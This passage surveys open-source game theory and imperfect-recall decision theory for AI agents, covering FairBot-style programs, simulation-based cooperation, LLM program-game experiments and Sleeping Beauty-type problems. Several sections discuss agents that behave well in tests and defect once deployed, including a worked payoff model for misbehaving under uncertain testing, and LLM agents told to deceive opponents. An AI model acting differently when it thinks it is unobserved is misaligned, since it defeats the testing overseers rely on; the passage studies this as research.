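This seems to get something from nothing. It works because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic can express a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove that L is provable, and combining this with L, it can prove P. The system already has the conditional "if P is provable, then P", so P follows. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. L is therefore provable, and so is P. Mutual defection has no matching argument because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation.

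Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the proof. A program that provably cooperates with FairBot gets 3. A program that defects gets 1, because no proof of its cooperation exists, so no program can get 4.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot can search only proofs up to some maximum length, and that if the limit is high enough, a bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots still cooperate. The 2016 paper on bounded agents proves such a version.

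Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass. The first proof uses ordinary arithmetic, but the second uses a slightly stronger system that also assumes ordinary arithmetic is consistent. The stronger system is needed because FairBot defects against the program that always defects because it finds no proof of cooperation, and ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a program that would be best in some general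 sense, but every natural definition of "best" they tried ran into obstacles.

Cooperative equilibria of this kind exist alongside bad ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) finds all the equilibria when players choose from a library of eight programs. They fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players make some use of a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Two designers who know all this still have to settle on the same group. The lab addresses a related problem with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off.

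Proofs are also very hard to obtain outside the examples used in logic. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

### Cooperating after a simulation

In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that replaces the proof with a simulation. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it, and does the same.

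The 1% chance of cooperating unconditionally prevents the programs from simulating each other forever. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, the first probably simulates the second, which probably simulates the first, and so on, but the chain has a 1% chance of ending at each level. The probability that it is still going after n levels is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 0.7% after 500 levels and approaches zero. The average chain contains 99 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies the one it simulated, so the two real FairBots always cooperate.

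Suppose one person instead submits a program that always defects. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it with probability ε and otherwise copies its defection. The defector gets 4 × ε + 1 × (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε. If ε is 0.01, that is 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. A program that defects with probability q gets 3 − q × (2 − 3ε), so defecting never increases its payoff as long as ε is at most two thirds. In the charity example, a fund that always cleaned its own town would get 30,200 units when it could have had 40,000.

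This program only has to run its opponent, not understand it, so in principle it can handle an opaque neural network as easily as ten lines of code. It also responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code doesn't change its response. Like FairBot, it cooperates with unconditional cooperators even though it doesn't need to.

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, one simulation leads to about two, then four, then eight. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε, the probability that a program acts without simulating, is below one half, the process may never end. The chance that it ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε is 0.01. Simulating one opponent at random works in some three-player games, but it fails if a player needs to know who defected first, because a program that sees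 one opponent defect in a simulation can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing somebody else.

In their solution, each program decides in advance how deep its simulations will go. The program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players, giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs then have lower counts, so the process has to end. The program also gets a record of what everyone did at each earlier step, as if the players had been meeting repeatedly, and it can use this record to punish whoever defected first. The program needs to save its results, because its average running time can be infinite if it repeats every simulation from scratch.

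If all the programs receive the same list of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. These are essentially all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's fragile programs could sustain. If each program has only a private list, they can't sustain some of these payoffs.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, but then everybody gets 9. With a shared list, the threat of lawyers keeps all three cooperating. With private lists, the first pirate can submit a program that defects three quarters of the time, depending on a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations. Each of the others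 then independently catches her at most three quarters of the time. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, so she gets 10.75 pieces on average. If they punish her by defecting instead, she still gets more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove, under a mild condition about programs finishing, that no programs relying on simulation can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

This limit does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma or the charity game. In both, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, and private lists are enough for such games. It is still an open question which outcomes simulation can sustain in general without shared randomness. Two of the researchers, together with Vojtěch Kovařík, have also studied a device that simulates all the players together, where the simulated players usually have access to the same device.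 It also supports the full range of outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as roughly a version of it that needs no central operator.

### Paying to simulate somebody

In the settings described so far, both sides could run each other's code without losing any payoff. It may be more realistic that only one side can inspect the other, and that doing so lowers its payoff. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, where the simulator gives up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other player is about to do.

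Economists use the trust game to study cooperation. The first player can send $10 to the second. The money triples on the way, so the second player receives $30 and can return some of it, for example $15. In theory, a selfish second player returns nothing, and the first player, expecting this, sends nothing. Real people usually send and return money, perhaps because they worry about their reputation or think that keeping everything is wrong. AI agents may not reliably have either motive.

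Suppose the receiver can return either $15 or nothing, and the sender can pay to find out which it will be. If the sender always paid, the receiver would always return the money. But then the sender would save the cost and send the money blindly, and the receiver would start to keep it. The equilibrium in which money changes hands lies in between:

- The receiver keeps the money just often enough to make simulation worth its cost. Simulating saves the sender $10 whenever the receiver would have kept the money, so if it costs $1, the receiver keeps the money 10% of the time.
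- The sender simulates just often enough to make the receiver indifferent. Returning the money leaves the receiver with $15. Keeping it yields $30, but only if the sender didn't look, so the sender looks half the time.

| Cost of simulating | Sender simulates | Receiver would keep the money | Sender's average gain | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 50% | 30% | $0.50 | $15 |
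| $1.00 | 50% | 10% | $3.50 | $15 |
| $0.10 | 50% | 1% | $4.85 | $15 |

As simulation gets cheaper, the sender's behaviour stays the same and the receiver becomes more honest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of breakpoints, a change in the cost does not affect the simulator's strategy and changes the other player's linearly. In their own example, Alice is deciding whether to trust a company's AI with her $100,000 savings, and can pay a programmer $7,000 to test it first. In one equilibrium, she tests it five times out of six and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Her game and the $10 version also have an equilibrium with no trust, because it is pointless to pay to inspect somebody who is almost certain to cheat.

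Simulation helps when the only obstacle to a better outcome is lack of trust in the simulated player. More exactly, suppose both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. Then, except when certain payoffs are tied, the option to simulate creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any ordinary one, as long as simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

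In other games, simulation can do harm. If one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. The ability to simulate can also leave the simulator worse off than it would be without it. Kovařík and colleagues give a game in which the simulated player would normally choose Left, which gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. Once the simulated player expects the simulator to simulate it and respond, it does better by choosing Right, because the simulator's best reply then gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2.

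Easy simulation can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, and the second keeps their savings behind a four-letter password. The first won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the first could easily simulate the second choosing a password, the first could steal the savings without risk. The second, foreseeing this, would refuse to start the business. In some other games, the best level of difficulty for simulation is somewhere between effortless and impractical. Making an agent easier to inspect therefore does not reliably improve cooperation.

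It would help to calculate the effect of simulation before opening up an agent's code. If simulation takes few resources and the payoffs have no coincidental ties or patterns, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, which is much easier than solving an ordinary game. Without that assumption about payoffs, a game with simulation can be as hard to solve as any game. It is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one. No fast method for this is known, and one would also make it possible to determine quickly, for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, whether a solution exists.

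These results assume that the simulator learns the outcome of the other player's coin tosses. If a receiver had a source of randomness that nobody could copy, simulating it would reveal only its probabilities. In the $10 game, it could plan to keep the money a third of the time. A sender who knew this would only break even by sending the money, before subtracting the cost of the simulation, so it would have no reason to pay for one. The same distinction between predicting an action and predicting a probability determined what learning programs did in Newcomb's problem. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies the harder case, where the simulator can't predict the coin tosses. In one game it analyses, every combination of fixed choices gives at least one player a reason to switch, so the only equilibrium has both players randomising.

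### Language models in program games

Early attempts to have programs read each other's code went badly. In a 2013 tournament, arbitrary programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Standard algorithms that learn by trial and error did little better, ending up at mutual defection in the program-game experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite. Language models might do better because they can read and write code.

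Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand this kind of code. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. To check that models were not just recognising famous strategies by name, the researchers removed comments and class names, then replaced all other names with meaningless strings. o4-mini's score fell only to 84%. Models were significantly worse at judging programs that use randomness, which is a concern for ε-grounded FairBot and similar designs.

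The programs in this test respond to an opponent's past moves, so the model never has to predict a program that is reading the model's own code. This makes the test easier than a real program game in one important way. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python. The two new programs then played ten rounds with access to each other's code. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone,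 and some to use deception where it helped.

The instructions changed the code the agents wrote. Agents told to avoid deception mostly added defences against exploitation, and they were the main ones to imitate their opponent directly. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote feints into their programs, but they did not score much better than their opponents. That is encouraging, though the same model was on both sides, and a stronger model might deceive a weaker one more successfully. The programs also played ten rounds at a time, so ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't require reading code, could explain some of the cooperation.

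Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "programs" in a program game could also be prompts, which people write and language models interpret. Glass's experiment comes close to this. He wrote nine strategies as short documents in plain English. In each round, one strategy controls a sum of money and can split it equally with another or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first strategy would do.

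Strategies that shared only with suitable partners did best. The top scorer shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always took the money came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, because several others took advantage of it or punished it for supporting exploiters. Glass reports that conditional cooperation does well over a wide range of payoffs, but his scoring favours it because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. In a typical setting, a strategy gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

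The experiment avoids two difficulties that formal programs have. Rewording a document doesn't change how the model treats it, whereas one added comment breaks a program that looks for its own copy. And when the top scorer met itself, "share if they would share with me" was consistent with both sharing and taking, as it is for two FairBots, but the model chose sharing without Löb's theorem. Unlike a proof, however, the model's judgement can be wrong. Glass finds that misreadings sometimes lead a strategy to punish a cooperative partner. Being misread hurts a strategy about five times as much as misreading another, so there is a strong reason to make a strategy easy to understand.

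In this experiment, however, a neutral model applied each document as written. Two companies' agents would have no neutral model to do this. An agent might not follow its published strategy, and its owner could write the document to manipulate whichever model reads it.

### From short programs to real agents

A language model's code is mostly a very large set of numbers, and reading them reveals little about how the model will behave. That rules out proofs for now and leaves simulation, which is expensive when every step means running a large model. A designer could reduce the number of simulations by raising ε. At ε = 0.5, an ε-grounded FairBot needs only one on average, and cooperating is still an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But an agent that always defects would then get 2.5, close enough to the payoff from cooperating that a small error in the simulation or the payoffs could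 make defecting worthwhile.

The simulation also has to match the real agent, including its instructions and memories at the time. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a perfect copy. The other side could hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it. The sealed hardware proposed for agents that have to forget would help with this, but a company might still refuse to reveal its trade secrets. An agent that can tell a test from a real interaction can also cooperate during the test and then defect. Kovařík and colleagues expect such behavior to become harder to prevent as agents grow more capable.

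Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators and security teams could inspect a strategy written as a program before it runs, which they cannot do with a strategy hidden in a neural network. This use of open code doesn't depend on any equilibrium. Inspection would matter especially for pricing software, because two sellers who could read each other's programs could keep prices high in a single round, even if they had never dealt with each other before.

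Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that program games have a limitation that better engineering would not remove. Designers can analyse a program game to decide which program to submit, but the analysis doesn't explain how an agent should reason when it faces another agent whose code it can read. They think the designers' point of view may be appropriate, since people build these systems. Still, they would like a learning system that could discover something like ε-grounded FairBot for itself, but the standard learning algorithms that researchers have tried in program games tend to find mutual defection. An agent that reasoned for itself would also have to consider that it might be a simulation. In the trust game, a receiver who has just been given $30 may exist only because the sender is simulating it to find out what it would do with the money.

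## Agents that cannot tell which copy they are

If the receiver is a simulation, it should return some of the money, because that persuades the sender to trust the real receiver, but if it is real, it would rather keep everything. To weigh the two cases, it must assign a probability to being the simulation. Philosophers call such a belief self-locating, because it is about who, where or when one is. Their standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 article. Experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and make her forget each waking. The puzzle is what she should believe about the coin when she wakes.

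Conitzer and Oesterheld retell it with a car. A person drives, but an AI turns on and takes over if something goes badly wrong, such as the driver falling asleep. The car keeps no record of these events, perhaps to spare its owner embarrassment or a higher insurance premium, so the AI has no memory of being turned on before. Half of all drivers are good and have one serious problem while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. The AI has just turned on and must estimate how likely it is that its driver is good, which may affect when it hands back control.

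### One half or one third

Some people, known as halfers, answer 1/2. They reason that the AI learns nothing new by waking up, because it knew from the start that half of all drivers are good and that it would wake at least once with either kind.

Thirders count wakings instead. Among 100 such cars, the 50 good drivers cause 50 wakings and the 50 bad drivers cause 100. The driver is good in 50 of the 150 wakings, so thirders put the probability of a good driver at 1/3. The two camps agree on the number of drivers and wakings and disagree only about which to count.

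*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states both rules for any situation that an agent may face more than once without noticing. Under "generalized thirding", the probability of being at a particular point is the chance of reaching that point, divided by the expected number of times the agent faces the situation. For the good driver's one waking, that is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3. Under "generalized double halving", the probability of a whole course of events is its original probability, divided by the chance that the situation comes up at all. For the course of events with the good driver, that is 1/2 divided by 1, or 1/2.

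The word "double" refers to what a halfer thinks after learning that this is the first waking. A simple halfer starts with 1/2 for the good driver and 1/4 for each of the bad driver's two wakings. Ruling out the second waking leaves 1/2 out of 3/4, so the good driver's probability rises to 2/3. Such an agent is easy to exploit. Before anyone buys the car, it will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the driver is bad. At the first waking, after learning that it is the first, it will pay 66 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the driver is good. Exactly one of the tickets pays, so the agent spends $1.16 to get $1. A double halfer gives the good driver 1/2 both before and after learning that this is the first waking, so it doesn't buy the second ticket. A thirder moves from 1/3 to 1/2 and doesn't buy it either.

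### How software gets into this position

An AI agent's owner may erase its memory to protect other people's privacy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. Candidates may refuse to reveal their HIV status unless the system forgets everyone it turns down. *Conditional Recall* models a player who can itself decide, once during a game, to forget some of its own actions.

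Copying an agent has the same effect as erasing its memory. Suppose half of all households install an AI on one device and the other half install it on two. Each copy may not know whether it is the only one in the house. Or suppose an opponent has a 1/2 probability of simulating the agent once before dealing with the real one. When the agent is about to act, it may not know whether its opponent runs a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld say one can argue that both cases are equivalent to the Sleeping Beauty problem.

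This uncertainty can be useful to a regulator. In one hypothetical case, a trading strategy is profitable for the program using it but bad for the market, and hard to detect on a real exchange. A regulator could run copies of the trading programs on a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and fine their owners real money. A program that can't tell the two exchanges apart may conclude that the strategy isn't worth the risk. By contrast, in the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, software in some of the company's diesel cars detected when a test was under way.

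### Why betting does not settle it

Wrong probabilities usually lead to bad decisions, so one could try to settle the dispute by letting the AI bet and seeing which answer loses money. Conitzer describes this as a natural approach in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("de se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself).

Suppose that at every waking somebody offers the AI a ticket worth $1 if its driver is good. If it always buys at price c, it gains 1 − c with a good driver and loses 2c with a bad one, because it buys twice. The average is ½(1 − c) − ½(2c), which is positive only when c is below 1/3. An agent with a good plan would therefore pay up to 33 cents. What the AI actually pays depends on its decision theory as well as its probabilities:

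| Belief that the driver is good | Decision theory | Highest price it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | CDT | 33 cents |
| 1/2 | EDT | 33 cents |
| 1/2 | CDT | 50 cents |
| 1/3 | EDT | 20 cents |

Under CDT, the AI judges each purchase on its own, so it pays whatever it thinks the ticket is worth. Under EDT, it treats its choice as evidence of what it does at any other waking, where it has exactly the same information. It therefore counts the loss with a bad driver twice. This gives a halfer the right price, but a thirder's probability already accounts for the second waking, so a thirder counts that waking twice and becomes too cautious.

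Thirders thus tend to choose well with CDT, and halfers with EDT. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this a first approximation because both theories have several versions, some of which fail.

Some philosophers had argued that halfers could escape every Dutch book by adopting evidential decision theory (EDT). In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (2015), Conitzer constructed one in which followers of EDT are certain to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders. The Dutch book uses situations that look different to the agent but are symmetric.

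The car example can show how this works, with stakes chosen for easy arithmetic. At the first waking, a dashboard light is randomly blue or green. If there is a second waking, the light is the other colour. Suppose the AI sees blue. A good driver's car shows blue at some point with probability 1/2, and a bad driver's car always does. Double halfers and thirders now agree that the driver is bad with probability 2/3. Somebody offers the AI a bet that wins $1 if the driver is bad and loses $3 if the driver is good, and would make the same offer under a green light. Nothing favours either colour, so an AI that follows EDT assumes it will accept under both colours or neither. If the driver is bad, it would win the bet twice, so accepting looks worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, and the AI accepts. It had also accepted a bet with a small expected gain before the car was sold, when good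 and bad drivers were equally likely.

| | Good driver | Bad driver |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the sale | +$2.60 | −$2.40 |
| Bets on waking | −$3.00 | +$2.00 |
| Total | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

A follower of CDT turns down the offers on waking, because it counts only one bet at a time and expects to lose 33 cents on each. A follower of EDT can escape by denying that its choice under blue is evidence about its choice under green, but this is hard to maintain for a program whose code treats the colours alike. A double halfer could also treat both colours as a single situation, which returns its probability of a bad driver to 1/2 and leads it to turn the bets down. A thirder who did the same would still assign a probability of 2/3 and accept.

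CDT is no safer in general, since its followers lose money on the two-box bet that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a game in which followers of CDT lose $5, while followers of EDT gain $5 on average, because each player's partner reasons the way she does. The post defends followers of CDT as in Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that one who alone had refused to open her box would have expected to lose $15.

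### The absentminded driver

Economists found the same difficulty in a problem where the agent's choices determine how often it has to choose. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

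He cannot plan to take the second exit, because whatever he decides in the bar applies at both junctions. Always exiting gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. But he can decide to continue with some probability p at each junction. He then reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p².

| Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
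|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

The driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. An agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise when it acts alone. Randomising helps the driver because he can't tell the two junctions apart, so only chance can make him act differently at them.

The paradox is that he may want to change his plan on the way. Suppose he has no coin and plans to continue every time. At a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2 (half of 4) instead of the 1 he gets by continuing. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and his preferences have not changed since.

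If he follows the best plan, he certainly reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3. A thirder who arrives at a junction therefore gives 3/5 to its being the first and 2/5 to its being the second. Under CDT, he assumes that he will follow the plan at any other junction, whatever he does at this one:

- Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

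He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it averages over junctions, so trips that reach both junctions count twice.

A halfer who follows EDT reaches the same plan more directly. He treats his choice as applying at both junctions, and since he was certain to reach at least one, his odds are the same as they were in the bar. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p² again and continues with probability 2/3. A halfer who follows CDT departs from the plan and does worse. He assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction, so he values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3.

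Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a thirder who assumes that his choice now fixes what he will do at later junctions, but not what he did at earlier ones. The only plan he would stick to is exiting with probability 5/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19. They find both this assumption and the one behind CDT appealing, but think neither is valid in every case. They have no doubt that a driver who can commit to a plan in the bar should commit to the best one, but they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox or which of the two kinds of belief is right.

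### When choices on the spot match the best plan

The driver's best plan passed two tests, one for thirders who use CDT and one for double halvers who use EDT. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in a 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, that in general the best advance plan always passes the EDT test, and every plan that passes the EDT test also passes the CDT test.

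Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved part of this, namely that the best plan passes the CDT test. The forum post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* gives a similar result in AI safety researchers' terms. "UDT" stands for updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen in advance, and "SIA" is a thirder's way of assigning probabilities.

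Neither test picks out the best plan alone. If the driver's payoffs were instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, he should always continue. But if he plans always to exit, he is sure that any junction he reaches is the first. Under CDT, he reasons that if he continues just this once, he will exit at the next junction and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. Under EDT, he reasons that continuing here means continuing at the next junction too, so he continues and gets 2.

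An agent using EDT can also get stuck on a worse plan when it faces two different situations. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game with three actions in one situation and two in another. The best plan, which randomises in the first situation, averages 1.25. A plan worth 1 passes the EDT test, because the agent would have to change its behaviour in both situations at once to do better. A plan worth 0 passes the CDT test, because improving on it would take two different actions on two visits to the same situation, and the test covers only changes to one visit at a time. An agent can thus fail to coordinate with itself, much as two players can settle on a bad equilibrium.

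### How hard it is to find a good plan

The designer of a forgetful agent can avoid these traps by working out the best plan beforehand, if a computer can find it. Computer scientists studied forgetful agents partly because poker programs simplify the game by deliberately forgetting details. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) studied players whose payoffs fall as they use more computation, and who may therefore choose to forget. They found that planning in advance and reconsidering along the way can give different answers when players forget, but that under natural assumptions the two agree when payoffs account for computation.

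Tewolde and colleagues build on the fact that an agent's average payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities it chooses, like the driver's 4p − 3p². They also show how to turn any polynomial into a game, so finding the best plan is as hard as finding the highest point of a polynomial. The problem is NP-hard for agents with imperfect recall, although a computer can solve it quickly when the agent has perfect recall.

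One of their proofs uses logical puzzles made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A clause is chosen at random, and the agent answers "true" or "false" for each of its three letters in turn. Each time, it knows only the current letter, because it has forgotten the clause and its earlier answers. It gets 1 if its answers make the clause true and 0 otherwise. A plan that guarantees a score of 1 solves the whole puzzle, and deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a classic NP-hard problem. The driver's problem with repeated junctions does not arise here, because the agent never meets the same letter twice in one play.

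The difficulty depends on which kind of plan one is looking for:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan reaches a given average payoff | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Find a plan that passes the EDT test | No efficient approximation scheme unless NP = ZPP |
| Find a plan that approximately passes the CDT test | CLS-complete in many games |
| Decide whether any plan that passes a given test reaches a given payoff | NP-hard for both tests |

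The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that can be restated as whether some real numbers satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities. Its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP. Gimbert and colleagues (2020) had already proved the result in the first row. ZPP contains the problems that a randomised program can solve without error and, on average, quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that ZPP equals NP. An efficient approximation scheme would get arbitrarily close to a solution, in a time that grows only moderately with the precision required.

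CLS ("continuous local search") contains problems in which one improves a solution by small smooth steps until no further step helps. A solution always exists, though finding it may take a very long time. Problems in this class are unlikely to be NP-hard. Finding a plan that passes the CDT test belongs to CLS because the plans that pass are exactly the points where no small change in the probabilities improves the payoff to a first approximation. Programs can look for these plans by repeatedly making small changes that raise the payoff. The proof that the problem is in CLS covers games, including Sleeping Beauty and the absentminded driver, where one can easily compute a minimum for how often the agent reaches each situation it reaches at all.

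A player can still compute its best reply quickly if its memory loss comes only from forgetting its own actions, the case studied in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016).

A two-player zero-sum game becomes NP-hard to solve if even one player forgets, and some games with forgetful players have no Nash equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham showed in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) that an equilibrium always exists under an extension of Piccione and Rubinstein's approach, which treats each visit to a junction as a separate self. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues study how hard such equilibria are to compute. One of their examples is a team whose members can't communicate freely, which can be treated as a single forgetful player.

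Forgetting also lowers the agent's payoff. A driver who could count junctions would get 4 instead of 4/3. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study this loss in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*.

### Solving larger problems

Researchers worked on such problems with pen and paper until 2026, when Tewolde and colleagues built the first set of benchmarks for them. Some of its 61 problems are random, and others are about testing an AI in simulation. The rest resemble the game Battleship, with a player who forgets every shot that missed, as the blood-donor system forgets unsuitable candidates.

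In their simplest testing problem, an owner tests an agent with probability 4/5 before deploying it. After a first test, the owner runs a second, again with probability 4/5. The agent can't tell tests from deployment. It gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, its average payoff is (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g), where the first factor is the probability that the owner deploys it.

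Without any tests, this agent would always misbehave. With them, its best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an average payoff of 2.43. But the tests work as much by catching bad agents as by improving their behavior. An agent that always misbehaves gets through only when there is no test, so it does harm in 20% of cases. An agent following the best plan gets through more often and does harm in about 22%. Always misbehaving, which has an average payoff of 2, also meets the CDT criterion, because behaving well slightly more often lowers the payoff. A program that raises its payoff in small steps would settle on always misbehaving only if it started out behaving well less than about 2% of the time.

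Tewolde and colleagues compared several methods on the 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches directly for the best plan, while the other methods search for plans that pass the CDT test. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the payoff most, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step size. Regret matching, known from poker programs, keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the agent's actual mix, then plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals. The "plus" version resets negative totals to zero.

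| Method | Finished within the limits | Matched the best payoff any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| Regret matching plus | 90% | 70% |

Gurobi failed on testing problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes, and on other problems with more than about 20,000. On one testing problem with four million, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching plus took seven. The researchers conclude that regret matching consistently beats common methods such as gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. Its lead over AMSGrad is less clear, because AMSGrad finished more often. However, the researchers gave AMSGrad the best of 27 settings on each problem, while regret matching has no settings to adjust.

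In the main results, wherever Gurobi found the best plan, the faster methods found one worth just as much. This is encouraging for designers because, in theory, a plan that passes the CDT test can be arbitrarily bad, and the researchers constructed a problem where all the faster methods find such a plan. For most of the large problems, however, nobody knows how good the best plan is.

### What remains of the philosophers' question

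Plans that pass the CDT test seem easier to compute, and Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this counts in the test's favour. It may for an engineer who needs a plan quickly, but these plans are easier to compute largely because the test accepts more plans, including bad ones. Ease of computation also has no bearing on whether the car's AI should believe 1/2 or 1/3, and the theorems don't favour either answer. The best plan passes both tests, and the tests are identical in games where no situation comes up twice in the same play. We therefore can't tell which probability an agent holds by watching it choose well, because another probability with another decision theory would lead to the same choices.

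A designer often doesn't need to settle what the AI "really" ought to believe. To decide when the AI should hand back control, she can compare the average results of different rules over all drivers. If she wants the AI to report a probability that the driver is good, she has to choose how to score the reports, and she knows which score she cares about. The most accurate report is 1/3 if every report counts equally, because bad drivers cause twice as many reports, and 1/2 if every driver counts equally.

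In some of the lab's work, researchers start with a plan and look for beliefs that fit it. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer return to Newcomb's problem. The agent might be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to put in the million. If so, taking one box causes the million to be there, and even CDT may recommend it. Suppose the agent gives probability s to being the simulation and cares about the money the real agent will get. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 with probability s, and taking both gains $1,000 with probability 1 − s. CDT then favours one box whenever s is above about 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues study generalisations of this approach. A philosopher may object that an agent should believe it is in a simulation only if that is likely, whether or not the belief is profitable.

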